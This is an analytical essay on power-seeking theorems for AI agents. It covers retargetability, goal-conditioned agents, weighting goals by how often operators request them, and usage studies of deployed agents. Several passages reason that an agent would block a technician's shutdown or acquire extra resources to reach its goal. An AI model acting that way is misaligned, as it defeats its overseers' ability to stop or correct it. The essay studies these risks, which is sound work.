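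In a larger environment, the ratio could be far higher. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately, but they don't calculate the figure. The bound counts only whole copies of $A$ in $B$, so if $A$ has two equivalent options and $B$ has three, the theorem guarantees a ratio of 1. The more natural ratio of 3/2 remains a conjecture.

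### Retargeting over actions and over outcomes

The longest example in the paper is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. It is difficult for learning algorithms because rewards are so rare. Here $\theta$ is the reward function given to a training process. Retargetability is a property of that process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. Changing $\theta$ therefore means doing a new training run rather than giving the same network a new instruction.

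At the start, the player stands at the top of a ladder and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Let $A$ contain only "down" and let $B$ contain the other four. An agent that picks whichever first action has the highest reward is 4-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that a simple learning algorithm is also retargetable. The algorithm tests first actions for 100 trials, exploring with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise repeating the action that looks best. It then settles on the action with the highest recorded reward. They show that it finds the best action with probability at least $1-(1-\varepsilon/4)^{100}$, which is about 92% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ this lower bound is under 3%, so the argument depends on a reasonable amount of exploration.

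Now suppose that the player dies unless the first action is "down". An agent that is retargetable over actions still tends to choose one of the other four, and so it tends to die. An agent that is retargetable over outcomes, such as which room it ends up in, tends to go down the ladder, because nearly all of those outcomes require it to be alive. The predictions are opposite for the same game, so we have to know what $\theta$ assigns values to before applying the theorem. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but also less useful in practice. Someone who trains a robot usually cares about what it achieves, not which motor it moves first.

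### Leaving the first room

The main question about the game is whether the agent will leave the first room. Turner and Tadepalli let the agent act for 1,000 steps and consider every screen it could see at the end. Some of these screens can appear only if the agent has left the room, while the others can appear even if it stayed.

They begin with an agent that maximises the reward of the final screen, where $\theta$ can assign any number to any screen. If final screens reached by leaving are at least $n$ times as common as those reached by staying, the agent is $n$-fold retargetable towards leaving. They prove this step but argue only informally that $n$ is very large, on the grounds that leaving makes many more combinations of rooms, points and items possible.

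A reward function with an unrelated number for every screen would look like random noise to a person. The paper therefore also considers a more realistic kind, which has only four weights and adds up the items that the agent is holding:

$$R=\alpha_{\text{key}}k+\alpha_{\text{sword}}s+\alpha_{\text{torch}}t+\alpha_{\text{amulet}}a$$

Here $k$, $s$, $t$ and $a$ are the numbers of keys, swords, torches and amulets. If the agent stays in the first room, it can end up with a key or nothing. If it leaves, it can end up with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, among other combinations. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for positive weights, at least three times as many arrangements of the weights favour leaving as favour staying. The game and the agent's skill are unchanged, but the guaranteed ratio falls from an enormous number to 3 because the rewards are described differently.

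Both results assume an agent that can find the best final screen. For a learning algorithm, the outcome depends on what it discovers during training. DQN (the deep Q-network), an algorithm from 2015 for learning Atari games, scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* in published tests. Turner and Tadepalli infer from that score that DQN can't be retargeted out of the first room:

1. A score of zero means that DQN never picked up the first key.
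2. All the other items are outside the first room, and the agent needs a key to get out.
3. Every step in its training therefore had a reward of zero, and would have had the same reward under any choice of the four weights.
4. Changing the weights would leave the training data unchanged, so the algorithm would learn the same behaviour and stay in the room.

DQN thus behaves like the stubborn chooser. The inference is convincing, though it relies on published scores rather than a new experiment with different weights.

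Next, suppose an algorithm can also explore three rooms to the right, one of which contains a sword, and all the weights are positive and different. If the trained agent stays in the first room with the key, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, since otherwise the agent would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two weights makes the sword more valuable, so the algorithm then trains an agent that leaves to get it. The algorithm is therefore simply retargetable out of the room.

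This argument is semi-formal. Turner and Tadepalli also assume that the agent can end up with both the key and the sword, which is worth more than either alone when both weights are positive. A very good agent would therefore leave under every choice of weights, and the algorithm would be retargetable only in the trivial sense that the random chooser is. The swap matters only for an algorithm that is good enough to find the sword but doesn't learn to collect both.

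The weights must differ because permuting the rewards changes nothing if they are all zero. An untrained network tends to stay in the first room by default, so the all-zero reward function favours staying and has no permuted variant that favours leaving. A training process with such a default can't even be simply retargetable unless $\Theta$ excludes the all-zero reward function.

### From better training to power-seeking

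Go-Explore, which solved *Montezuma's Revenge* in 2021, stores the places it has found and how to get back to them. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be more retargetable than DQN because it can discover more of the outcomes that different weights might favour. They generalise this comparison with an example in which the game gives a reward of 1 for being in the starting state and 0 everywhere else. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. If the rewards for being in the starting state and finishing the game are swapped, most algorithms of the time would fail, because they would never reach the end and so never receive the reward, but an algorithm that explored enough would learn to finish.

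On this basis they speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because people can retarget them towards different kinds of outcome. They predict that once reinforcement learning is capable enough, the agents it trains will tend to seek power in the real world. They think the agents of 2022 didn't resist shutdown, as an optimal policy would have, because those agents couldn't learn such complicated behaviour. The prediction also depends on a guess, which they label as speculation, that different reward functions would give a trained agent different internal goals.

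Better training leads to more power-seeking only if the agent does not seek power by default. DQN is stuck in the first room, so any improvement that lets the weights affect its behaviour can only make it leave more often. But suppose an algorithm always trains Pac-Man to survive, whatever the reward function. If we improve it until its agents maximise whatever reward they receive, survival will become less common, because the agents will die whenever death has the highest utility, which is two times out of six in the table. Resisting shutdown in the real world takes skill, so weak agents are probably like DQN. It is less clear whether the analogy holds for an agent that has already learned to stay on.

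Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that the tendency appears before training is complete. If a procedure converges to one with the tendency as it runs, they expect it to have the tendency after some finite time, under fairly mild conditions. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly improves its estimates of each state's value until it finds an optimal policy. The conjecture would extend the 2021 theorems to value iteration that stops early, but it doesn't specify how early it can stop.

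### Exceptions and later reservations

Turner and Tadepalli list three situations in which their results don't apply or shouldn't worry us. The AI may be aligned with human interests, in which case we might want it to protect itself, as with a robotic cartographer that should avoid being deactivated. Its decision-making may not be retargetable, or it may be retargetable only over things like actions and not over final outcomes. They also don't yet see how to apply the theorem to environments with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. A physical robot that sees its surroundings through a camera is arguably in such an environment.

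The paper is more cautious than the dissertation that includes it as a chapter. In the dissertation, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also put the chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%, unless the field changed course. He offered this estimate as an opinion, and the theorems can't support such an estimate.

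Turner's view of the theory has changed since then. A footnote in the paper already warns that it uses "reward function" loosely to describe what a trained agent wants. When he introduced the paper to other safety researchers online, he thought it had a real chance of applying to realistic agents, unlike the 2021 paper. But he had put off sharing it because he believed common worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided and the paper might encourage them. He also thought it repeated, in a milder form, the 2021 paper's mistake about the role of reward.

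In an earlier online debate, another researcher told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, and Turner disagreed. He now says he was very wrong, and that ignoring the objection was a serious error that made his work much less useful. By September 2024 he was also less pessimistic about the technical problem of aligning AI. He still thinks the theorems reveal something interesting about agents that plan with an internal utility function. On that reading, $\theta$ is the utility function inside the agent, not the reward function its trainers wrote. Whether training produces such a utility function is a separate question.

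## What "most goals" means for one trained agent

For Turner and Tadepalli, changing the parameter $\theta$ means training a new network, so retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. A claim about most values of $\theta$ therefore covers a large family of possible networks, and nobody will ever train more than a few of them. A goal-conditioned agent is trained once, and afterwards anyone with access to the goal input can redirect it, so retargetability and power-seeking are both properties of the same network.

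*Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a recent agent of this kind. A single policy learns to play Craftax, a survival and crafting game, and the training program assigns it a goal at the start of each episode. The policy gets a reward of 1 at the step where it achieves that goal and 0 at every other step, so achieving a different goal earns nothing. Once its estimated success rate on another goal reaches a set threshold, the policy can also call itself with that goal and pursue it for a while instead of the assigned one. A log of these calls would show which goals the policy uses as means to many others. That would be fairly direct evidence of instrumental convergence within a single network, at least for means that are on the list of goals.

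### The theorem with a goal input

Let $G$ be the set of goals that a trained agent accepts, and fix its starting state. Write $P(X\mid g)$ for the probability that the agent brings about an outcome in the set $X$ when given the goal $g$. The policy, the environment and $g$ determine this probability. When Turner and Tadepalli analyze a training process, they have to average over the policies that the same $\theta$ might produce. A trained agent has only one policy, so an engineer can estimate $P(X\mid g)$ by running the agent repeatedly with $g$ as input.

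The definition of n-fold retargetability from $A$ to $B$ is the same as before, with $P(X\mid g)$ in place of $f(X\mid\theta)$. Each accepted goal that makes $A$ more likely than $B$ must have $n$ permuted variants that make $B$ more likely than $A$. The agent must accept all of these variants, and no two goals may share a variant. The theorem then implies that, in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many accepted goals favour $B$ as favour $A$.

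The same counting proof applies, because the count doesn't depend on whether the parameter enters before or after training. But the conclusion is now about the inputs of an existing network.

The theorem requires only that permutations of some list of items act on the goals, and the items can be states or observations. For a goal that names an outcome, the natural items are the outcomes, so we permute which outcome the goal names and then look up the input for the new outcome. Permuting the numbers inside the input would be a mistake. If a robot arm's target has the coordinates (30, 50), swapping the numbers gives only (50, 30), which is one of the many other places the arm could go. The Craftax policy receives its goals as text that has passed through a fixed language encoder, and shuffling the encoder's output would probably give a meaningless goal.

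### Why "reach this state" goals form one orbit

Many goal-conditioned agents accept goals of the form "reach state $s$". The reward function for such a goal is 1 in state $s$ and 0 everywhere else, like the eight reward functions that formed one orbit in the eight-state environment. Permuting the states only moves the 1, so these reward functions form a single orbit for any number of states. Turner and colleagues give this example when they define "orbit". If the agent accepts only some of these goals, the accepted part of the orbit corresponds to the states available as targets.

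This makes "most" much easier to interpret. Reward functions in general fall into infinitely many orbits, and the theorem gives a separate inequality for each one. With a list of $N$ targets, there is only one orbit and one inequality, and the share of goals that favour $B$ is a fraction with denominator $N$. Given enough time, an engineer could find this share by trying every goal.

Longer instructions behave similarly. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers composite goals, which can require an agent to achieve several sub-goals in sequence. A simple example is an instruction to visit one state and then a different one. A permutation can turn any such ordered pair of states into any other, so these instructions also form a single orbit, with $N(N-1)$ members.

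### An illustration with 100 outcomes

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent accepts 100 goals, each for a different final outcome. One outcome is shutdown, nine are achievable with what the agent already has, and the other 90 require an extra resource, such as more computing time.

Suppose the agent always reaches the outcome named in its input. *General agents contain world models* calls such an agent an optimal goal-conditioned agent, meaning that it achieves every goal in the set with the highest probability any policy could. The paper calls this standard unreasonable for realistic agents, and real networks do make errors, but assuming perfection keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that acquiring the resource takes time, so the agent acquires it only when it has a use for it.

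| Outcome that the goal names | Number of goals | Acquires the resource | Shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | No | Yes |
| Needs no extra resource | 9 | No | No |
| Needs the resource | 90 | Yes | No |

The agent acquires the resource for 90% of its goals and shuts down for 1%.

The theorem gives the same figures. Let $A$ contain the ten outcomes that don't need the resource and $B$ the 90 that do. Divide $B$ into nine groups of ten, and let $\phi_i$ swap the members of $A$ with those of group $i$. Each goal in $A$ then has nine variants in $B$, one per group, and no two goals share a variant. The agent is 9-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$, so at least $9\times10=90$ goals must lead it to acquire the resource. By the same reasoning, the agent is 99-fold retargetable away from shutdown.

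A theorem becomes useful when there are too many goals to list in a table like this one. For example, a goal could give each of the 100 outcomes a different score, and the agent would bring about whichever outcome scores highest. The orbit of such a goal has $100!$ members, but by the same swaps, at least 90% of them lead the agent to acquire the resource.

Longer instructions increase the share. If each instruction names two different tasks to do in order, chosen from the 99 tasks other than shutdown, there are $99\times98=9{,}702$ possible instructions. Only $9\times8=72$ of them avoid every task that needs the resource. The agent therefore acquires the resource for 99.3% of instructions, compared with 90.9% when each instruction names a single task.

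### Obedience to a shutdown goal

The agent in the illustration does whatever its input names, so it shuts down every time the goal is shutdown. It is also 99-fold retargetable away from shutdown, because that figure describes the other 99 goals. To make it shut down, the operator only has to change the input, whereas an agent trained on one fixed reward function that favours staying on would need new training before it shut down willingly.

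Conflict arises when someone tries to stop the agent without entering the shutdown goal. Suppose the input names outcome 57, and a technician comes to unplug the agent before it gets there. Once unplugged, the agent has no chance of reaching outcome 57, so if it can easily block the technician and still reach the outcome, blocking is optimal. The same holds for every unfinished goal except shutdown. Pulling the plug makes the agent fail at a goal it still has. Entering the shutdown goal avoids this by changing what counts as success, though the technician may see the two as equivalent.

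Whether a trained agent would block the technician depends on what it can do and what it has learned. A policy trained in a simulator where nobody ever pulls a plug may have no particular response to someone who does. The Craftax policy receives its goal at the start of an episode, so a shutdown goal would be useful between episodes but not during one. To interrupt a run, an operator needs software that can change the goal mid-episode, and an agent might have reasons to interfere with that change.

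### Conditions for the result to carry over

The illustration gives such a lopsided count because it meets four conditions. Each of them can fail:

- **The goal set must be rich in permutations.** If the developer offers shutdown, the nine modest goals and only five of the goals that need the resource, the agent acquires it for 5 goals out of 15. The network is the same as before, but most of its goals no longer require the resource.
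- **The goals must be about outcomes.** An instruction such as "answer in French" or "move the left arm first" restricts how the agent acts. Permuting it produces other ways of acting, and a count of those says little about what the agent will need.
- **The policy must respond to its input.** A network that acquires the resource whatever its goal does so for 100% of goals. It satisfies the theorem trivially, but it also ignores the shutdown goal.
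- **Most outcomes must require power.** If 90 outcomes needed nothing extra and nine needed the resource, the same obedient agent would acquire it for only 9% of its goals.

An engineer who looked only at the 90 demanding goals couldn't tell the obedient agent from the unresponsive one, because both acquire the resource every time. They differ only on the other ten goals, where the obedient agent leaves the resource alone and the unresponsive agent still takes it. Tests of real systems for power-seeking should therefore include plenty of goals that don't require power.

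What counts as power also depends on the agent. POWER averages the returns of an ideal agent, but in an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a version for agents with limited abilities. Their function pol takes a reward function and a discount factor and outputs the best policy that the agent knows about. A goal-conditioned network is close to such a function. Replacing the optimal return with the return of pol's policy gives a measure of how well placed this particular agent is.

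Their example has two regions. The left region contains two final states, both easy to find. The right region contains three, but only one is easy to find. To reach either of the others, the agent has to pick a single correct action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be any of the five final states. An ideal agent can achieve three of the five goals from the right region and two from the left. An agent that hasn't discovered the two rare actions can achieve only one from the right, so the left region gives it more power. Similarly, a network that never learned to spend money gains no power from having it.

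### Thorstad's objection

Tarsney interprets "most goals" as a statement of ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no reason to favour one outcome over another, so we should treat every permutation of a utility function as equally likely. But the operator of a goal-conditioned agent can read its goal. An obedient agent is certain to acquire the resource if its goal is outcome 57 and that outcome requires the resource, and certain not to if its goal is shutdown. The 90% figure describes the list of goals, not the probability of anything in a particular run.

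Tarsney's definition of a randomly generated utility function also gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, whereas a list of 100 targets leaves out nearly all of them. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a path that offers everything another path offers and something more. This result is less applicable to an agent with a short list of goals, because the extra options may be irrelevant to every goal on the list. For example, money might let a warehouse robot buy a violin, but that gives the robot no reason to acquire money if none of its goals involves violins.

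Thorstad raises the more serious challenge, calling the permutations "motivationally inert". He imagines an agent in the eight-state environment that values shutdown at 3, the states $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ at 2, $r_1$ and $r_2$ at 1, and the rest at 0. This agent shuts down, and its permuted variants play no part in that choice, even though most of them don't shut down. Its orbit has 1,680 members, and if they maximise average reward, shutting down is strictly best for only 321 of them, or 19%.

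Thorstad suggests that the theorems must therefore be about agents that could easily have existed. On this reading, the agent that shuts down was lucky, because with a slightly different design or training environment it would have ended up with one of the permuted sets of values. So if we train many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad rejects this using his street-crossing example, since he doesn't think a different upbringing could easily have swapped the values he gives to helping the old lady and robbing her. If he also values blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four values give a crime the highest value, but that doesn't mean he had a 75% chance of becoming a criminal. He concludes that we need assumptions about how an agent learns, and in what environment, before we can use a count of value functions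 to judge how it is likely to behave.

Goal inputs partly answer this objection. An operator can produce a permuted variant of a goal by changing the input, so these variants are no longer merely agents that might have existed. If a robot accepted a list of values for helping and robbing, one edit would make the reversal that Thorstad finds so implausible in his own case. This is a good reason not to build a robot with that input. A developer who lets users name only the street to cross has removed the robbing variant from $G$. A network may also have learned to refuse some goals, as many language models have, so entering the reversed values might not produce a robber.

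The objection still holds for any single goal. When the input names shutdown, the 90 goals that need the resource have no more effect on the network's behavior than permutations of Thorstad's values have on his. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes a similar point about the original theorem, which gives tendencies across a space of goals, not facts about any fixed agent. The obedient network is goal-conditioned, however, so it is a fixed fact about the network that 90 of its 100 inputs lead it to acquire the resource, much as it is a fact about a taxi driver that most requested destinations require fuel. The operator's choice of goal determines which of the network's dispositions it acts on, without changing the dispositions themselves.

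The further assumptions Thorstad demands must therefore be about how people use the agent, rather than how it was trained. The count gives every goal equal weight, regardless of how often anyone will enter it. The figure would be 90% whether operators used only the 90 goals that need the resource or never used any of them.

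## The goals that operators actually give

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. With a goal-conditioned agent, an engineer can measure the difference from the request log. The agent's deployment distribution of goals, $\mu(g)$, is the share of requests that name each goal $g$.

### A weighted bound

The counting proof of Turner and Tadepalli needs only a small change. Pick an orbit, and let $S_A$ and $S_B$ be the sets of its accepted goals that favour $A$ and $B$. Write $\mu(S_A)$ for the share of requests that name a goal in $S_A$, and likewise for $S_B$. Suppose that the agent is $n$-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$, and that each retargeted goal is at least $c$ times as likely as the goal it came from:

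$$\mu(\phi_i\cdot g)\;\geq\; c\,\mu(g)\quad\text{for every } g\in S_A \text{ and } i=1,\dots,n$$

1. The permutation $\phi_1$ turns the goals in $S_A$ into a group of different goals in $S_B$. Each is at least $c$ times as likely as its original, so the group receives a share of at least $c\,\mu(S_A)$.
2. The same is true of $\phi_2,\dots,\phi_n$, and no two groups overlap. Together they receive at least $nc\,\mu(S_A)$.
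3. All of these groups lie inside $S_B$, so

$$\mu(S_B)\;\geq\; nc\,\mu(S_A).$$

If all goals are equally likely, then $c=1$ and we recover the original theorem. If the agent always brings about what its goal favours, the same inequality holds for outcomes, so the probability of $B$ is at least $nc$ times that of $A$. If the agent makes mistakes, the inequality covers only the goals it receives.

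Now suppose that operators of the agent with 100 outcomes mostly want easy things:

| Outcome that the goal names | Number of goals | Share of requests | Share per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Needs no extra resource | 9 | 95% | 10.6% |
| Needs the resource | 90 | 5% | 0.056% |

Each demanding goal is about 0.0053 times as likely as each easy one, so $c\approx0.0053$. As before, $A$ contains the ten outcomes that don't need the resource, and $n=9$. The bound on the ratio is $9\times0.0053\approx0.047$, and the true ratio is $0.05/0.95\approx0.053$. The tendency has reversed without any change to the network. The agent acquires the resource for 90% of its goals when each goal counts equally, but in only 5% of its runs.

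The reversal follows from the true ratio. A lower bound below 1 removes the guarantee but doesn't establish a reversal, because the true ratio could still be above 1. With $n=9$, the guarantee holds only if each demanding goal is at least one-ninth as likely as the easy goal it replaces.

The weighted bound also corrects for how finely someone divides up the list of goals. Suppose the developer adds 900 more demanding goals, and all 990 share the same 5% of requests. Then $n$ rises from 9 to 99, but $c$ falls by the same factor, and the bound stays at 0.047. However, $c$ depends on the least likely variant, so if nobody ever requested one of the demanding goals, $c$ would be 0 and the bound would be useless. We can avoid this by adding up the shares of each goal's $n$ variants and comparing the total with the share of the original.

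Before an agent is in use, there is no request log, so someone might assume that people give simple goals more often, with each extra bit of description halving a goal's probability. A permuted goal can be described as the original plus a swap, and specifying one of $n$ swaps takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. Those bits divide the probability by $n$, which cancels the factor of $n$ in the bound. If describing the family of swaps takes another $k$ bits, the guaranteed ratio is only about $2^{-k}$.

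These easy requests remove the agent's reason to acquire the resource, but not its reason to stop a technician from shutting it down. Weighting goals by how often operators use them raises the share that require the agent to keep running from 99% to 100%, because nobody enters the shutdown goal. The log also contains no evidence about whether the agent would obey that goal.

People who want to stop an agent may simply interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, interrupted it in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Many did so to correct it or supply missing information. If the software halts the agent without giving it a new goal, an interruption is more like the technician pulling the plug than an operator entering the shutdown goal.

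### What usage studies show

Most requests to chatbots look modest. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked for some output or a completed task, and 11% expressed views or feelings. Answering a question about a recipe rarely requires money or new permissions. But a system that only produces text has few ways to acquire them, so requests to agents are more informative.

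Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that its customers had built. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and it tended to overestimate human involvement.

Requests to agents are becoming more ambitious. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated how long each request to OpenAI's agent Codex would take an experienced person. In December 2025, 2.1% of sampled individual users sent at least one request that would take eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. These are shares of users, so the share of requests this long could be much smaller. Codex users were also unusual, making up fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users.

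The kind of work is changing too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classifies about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software (including deploying and monitoring it) rose from 14% to 21%. Operating software is more likely to involve servers and passwords. An estimate of $c$ from last year's log could therefore be badly out of date, partly because people ask for more as agents improve.

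None of these studies measured how much power a task needs, and their categories are poor substitutes:

- **Topics are too broad.** A 2026 study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), notes that OpenAI's category for seeking information covers everything from medical symptoms to celebrity trivia. "Operating software" could similarly mean restarting one program or taking over administration of a company's whole network.
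- **Working time measures something else.** A long proof might take a mathematician a week and require nothing but paper, while transferring control of a bank account takes a minute.
- **Single actions hide the total.** Anthropic examined customers' tool calls in isolation, so a hundred small purchases by one agent would look like a hundred unrelated events. Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to tasks with many steps, whereas $\mu$ counts each request once.
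- **Rare requests disappear.** To protect privacy, Anthropic left out groups of actions that came from too few customers. A handful of people asking for a great deal of power might never show up.

To estimate the ratio for a real agent, someone would have to record what the agent had at the start and end of each task, and determine whether it could have finished without what it gained.

### Do operators cause the convergence?

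For an obedient agent, the deployment distribution suggests a different explanation of instrumental convergence:

1. The agent acquires a resource only when its current goal requires it.
2. The operator chooses the goal.
3. So if the agent acquires the resource in most of its runs, this is because operators mostly choose goals that require it.

If this is right, people could prevent most power-seeking by making modest requests. A request to translate a letter gives the agent no reason to seek money. Most chatbot requests in the usage studies seem to be like this.

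However, the third step leaves out the environment. Suppose a rival fills up a shared computer, so the nine easy goals now also need extra computing time. Operators keep sending the same requests, but the share of runs in which the agent acquires the resource rises from 5% to 100%. Operators can also lower the share by supplying resources in advance. Johnston and colleagues found that the heaviest users among OpenAI's employees, those at the 99th percentile, ran about 71 hours of agent work a day by using several agents at once. These agents had plenty of computing time without seeking it. The operator's choices explain how often an agent acquires something only if we hold the agent's circumstances fixed.

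We also have reason to doubt that operators will keep making modest requests. Bostrom's thesis applies to people too. Their final goals differ widely, but money, access and influence help with most of them, and people with a capable agent can ask it for these things directly. An operator who says "find me investors" or "get me administrator access" is already asking for power, so the agent doesn't need to work out that power would be useful. This convergence would make $\mu$ favour the demanding goals.

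Competitive goals are demanding in another way. A trader who asks for profit usually wants as much as possible, more capital allows larger trades, and other traders are after the same money. Anthropic's sample of tool calls included a group in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit with little human direction, although the company couldn't tell whether the trades were real. A separate Anthropic report (2026) on how people use Claude found that quantitative trading was among the Claude Code topics that grew most at weekends. Conversations about starting a business also peaked at weekends. These findings show that people make such requests, but not how often.

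Long-running goals give an agent reasons to keep the access and resources it already has. An agent that must keep a website online for a year needs working passwords and a way to pay its bills throughout, even if it never acquires anything new.

Commercial pressure may also favour demanding requests. Anthropic found that work associated with better-paid occupations tended to use more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Conversations that produced apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation. Users supplied this computing power, so the agents didn't seek it, but the pattern suggests that the work people value most tends to need more resources.

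The argument therefore works for an obedient agent in a fixed environment, but the convergence remains and now comes from people. Even a low share of demanding requests may not be very reassuring, because 5% of a million requests a day is 50,000 acquisitions, and a single very large one could matter more than all the rest.

### Power on the operator's behalf

Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep the shop's website online during a sale, and the agent rents ten extra servers. Besides asking what goal the owner chose, we can ask who caused the acquisition, who controls the servers, and whether the owner expected the agent to rent them. The answer to one of these questions may not settle the others.

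The owner caused the acquisition in the sense that a different goal would have made the servers unnecessary. But the agent chose to rent servers when it could have simplified the pages, and a developer built a product that lets it spend money. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic studied, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Renting servers to meet a target would usually be an execution decision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of its abilities. If so, whoever decided that the agent could spend money without asking is partly responsible.

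Control of the servers depends on who holds the account. If the servers are in the owner's account, the owner has gained power and the agent can only use it. If the agent opened a new account and only it knows the password, the owner can cancel the servers only by telling the agent to do so. This works while the agent is obedient and the owner can still change its goal, but anyone who steals the owner's login also gains control of the servers. Entering the shutdown goal could make matters worse, because the agent would switch itself off as instructed and leave the servers running with nobody able to log in.

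The owner may have expected a few changed settings rather than ten new servers. This surprise can be harmless if the owner controls the account and can afford the bill. But an operator who tells an agent to break into a competitor's network foresees the result, wants it and controls what the agent obtains. The agent's obedience is part of the danger in this case, so making it more obedient to the operator would not help the competitor.

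Operators have less opportunity to notice that an agent is about to acquire resources when tasks are complicated. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. New Claude Code users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, so they were probably still watching, but interrupting an agent after it has rented servers is too late to prevent the acquisition.

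## Imperfect retargeting in trained networks

The agent with 100 outcomes always pursued the outcome that its input named. A real network has to turn the input into something it can act on, and this can go wrong in several ways. It may give two goals the same internal description, follow its surroundings instead of the goal, treat an unfamiliar goal as a familiar one, or represent a goal correctly and be unable to reach it. (It may also pursue the wrong objective competently, which is a separate problem.)

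Each failure can break one of the conditions for $n$-fold retargetability from $A$ to $B$: (1) each of the $n$ permutations must move the choice from $A$ to $B$, (2) the agent must accept every permuted goal, and (3) no two permuted goals may coincide.

### What a goal encoder has to keep

In the design that *DAGR* (2026) calls late fusion, the policy reads the outputs of a state encoder $h$ and a goal encoder $e$, like those in the value function of Schaul and colleagues:

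$$\pi(a \mid h(s), e(g))$$

The goal encoder doesn't take the state as input, so a goal has the same encoding wherever the agent is. If the encoder discards information about the goal, the policy can't recover it.

Some of that information is safe to discard. If goals are photographs, two pictures of the same room in different light should have the same encoding. Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, call an encoding sufficient if some policy that sees only $e(g)$ does as well as the optimal policy from every state and for every goal. They prove that one sufficient encoding is a list of how far the goal is from every state. It also ignores irrelevant noise, at least when each observation belongs to only one underlying state. For the delivery robot, which can power down only at its dock and can't return there, the distances in steps are:

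| Goal | From the dock | From the hall | From the lab | From the storeroom | From Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Lab | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Never |
| Storeroom | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| Off | 1 | Never | Never | Never | 0 |

A real environment has too many states for such a table, so Park and colleagues train a value function with two such encoders and give its goal encodings to the policy.

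Suppose an encoder kept only the first column. The hall and Off would both have the encoding 1, so the robot would do the same thing at its dock for either goal. Let $A$ contain Off and let $B$ contain the three rooms. A perfect robot is 3-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$. If the shared encoding makes the robot power down, swapping Off with the hall no longer changes its choice. Condition 1 fails, and two goals lead to $B$ and two to $A$, instead of three and one. If the shared encoding makes the robot drive out, all four goals lead to $B$. The conditions then hold vacuously, but the robot no longer powers down when its goal is Off.

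The lab and the storeroom also share the encoding 2, so some parcels go to the wrong room. The count doesn't change, because both goals still lead out of the dock. Condition 3 still holds because the inputs remain different, and it would fail only if we counted encodings instead of inputs.

### When the scene predicts the task

Robot policies provide the clearest evidence that a network's goal can fail to affect its behavior. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists recent success rates of 97% to nearly 99%.

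These scores are weak evidence of whether a model follows instructions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the training tasks with the objects moved very slightly. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) reached 91.7% without training a policy, by finding similar moments in the demonstrations and reusing the recorded actions.

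Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested OpenVLA-OFT without instructions. Its overall success rate fell from 97.1% to 69.1%. The rate barely changed on the Object tasks (98.4% to 98.2%), because each scene there has only one task, but it fell from 97.9% to 10.0% on the Goal tasks, which all share a scene. The model's success therefore depends on the instruction only when the image doesn't determine the task.

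Failure to retarget can look like robustness. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and found that rewording the instructions did less damage than most other changes, such as moving the camera. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, success fell almost to zero. In one run, the instruction named the butter, but the robot picked up the alphabet soup, which was the target in the original task.

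Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, measured how often this happens. They tested four policies on the LIBERO Object tasks and two of them on physical robots. They left each scene unchanged and changed only the object named in the instruction. The newly named object was always visible and within reach, and in the simulated tasks it had also appeared in the training data.

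| Setting | Approached the newly named object | Approached the original object |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, four policies | 0.5–13.0% | 86.5–98.3% |
| Physical robots, two policies | 4.2–10.8% | 80.8–94.2% |

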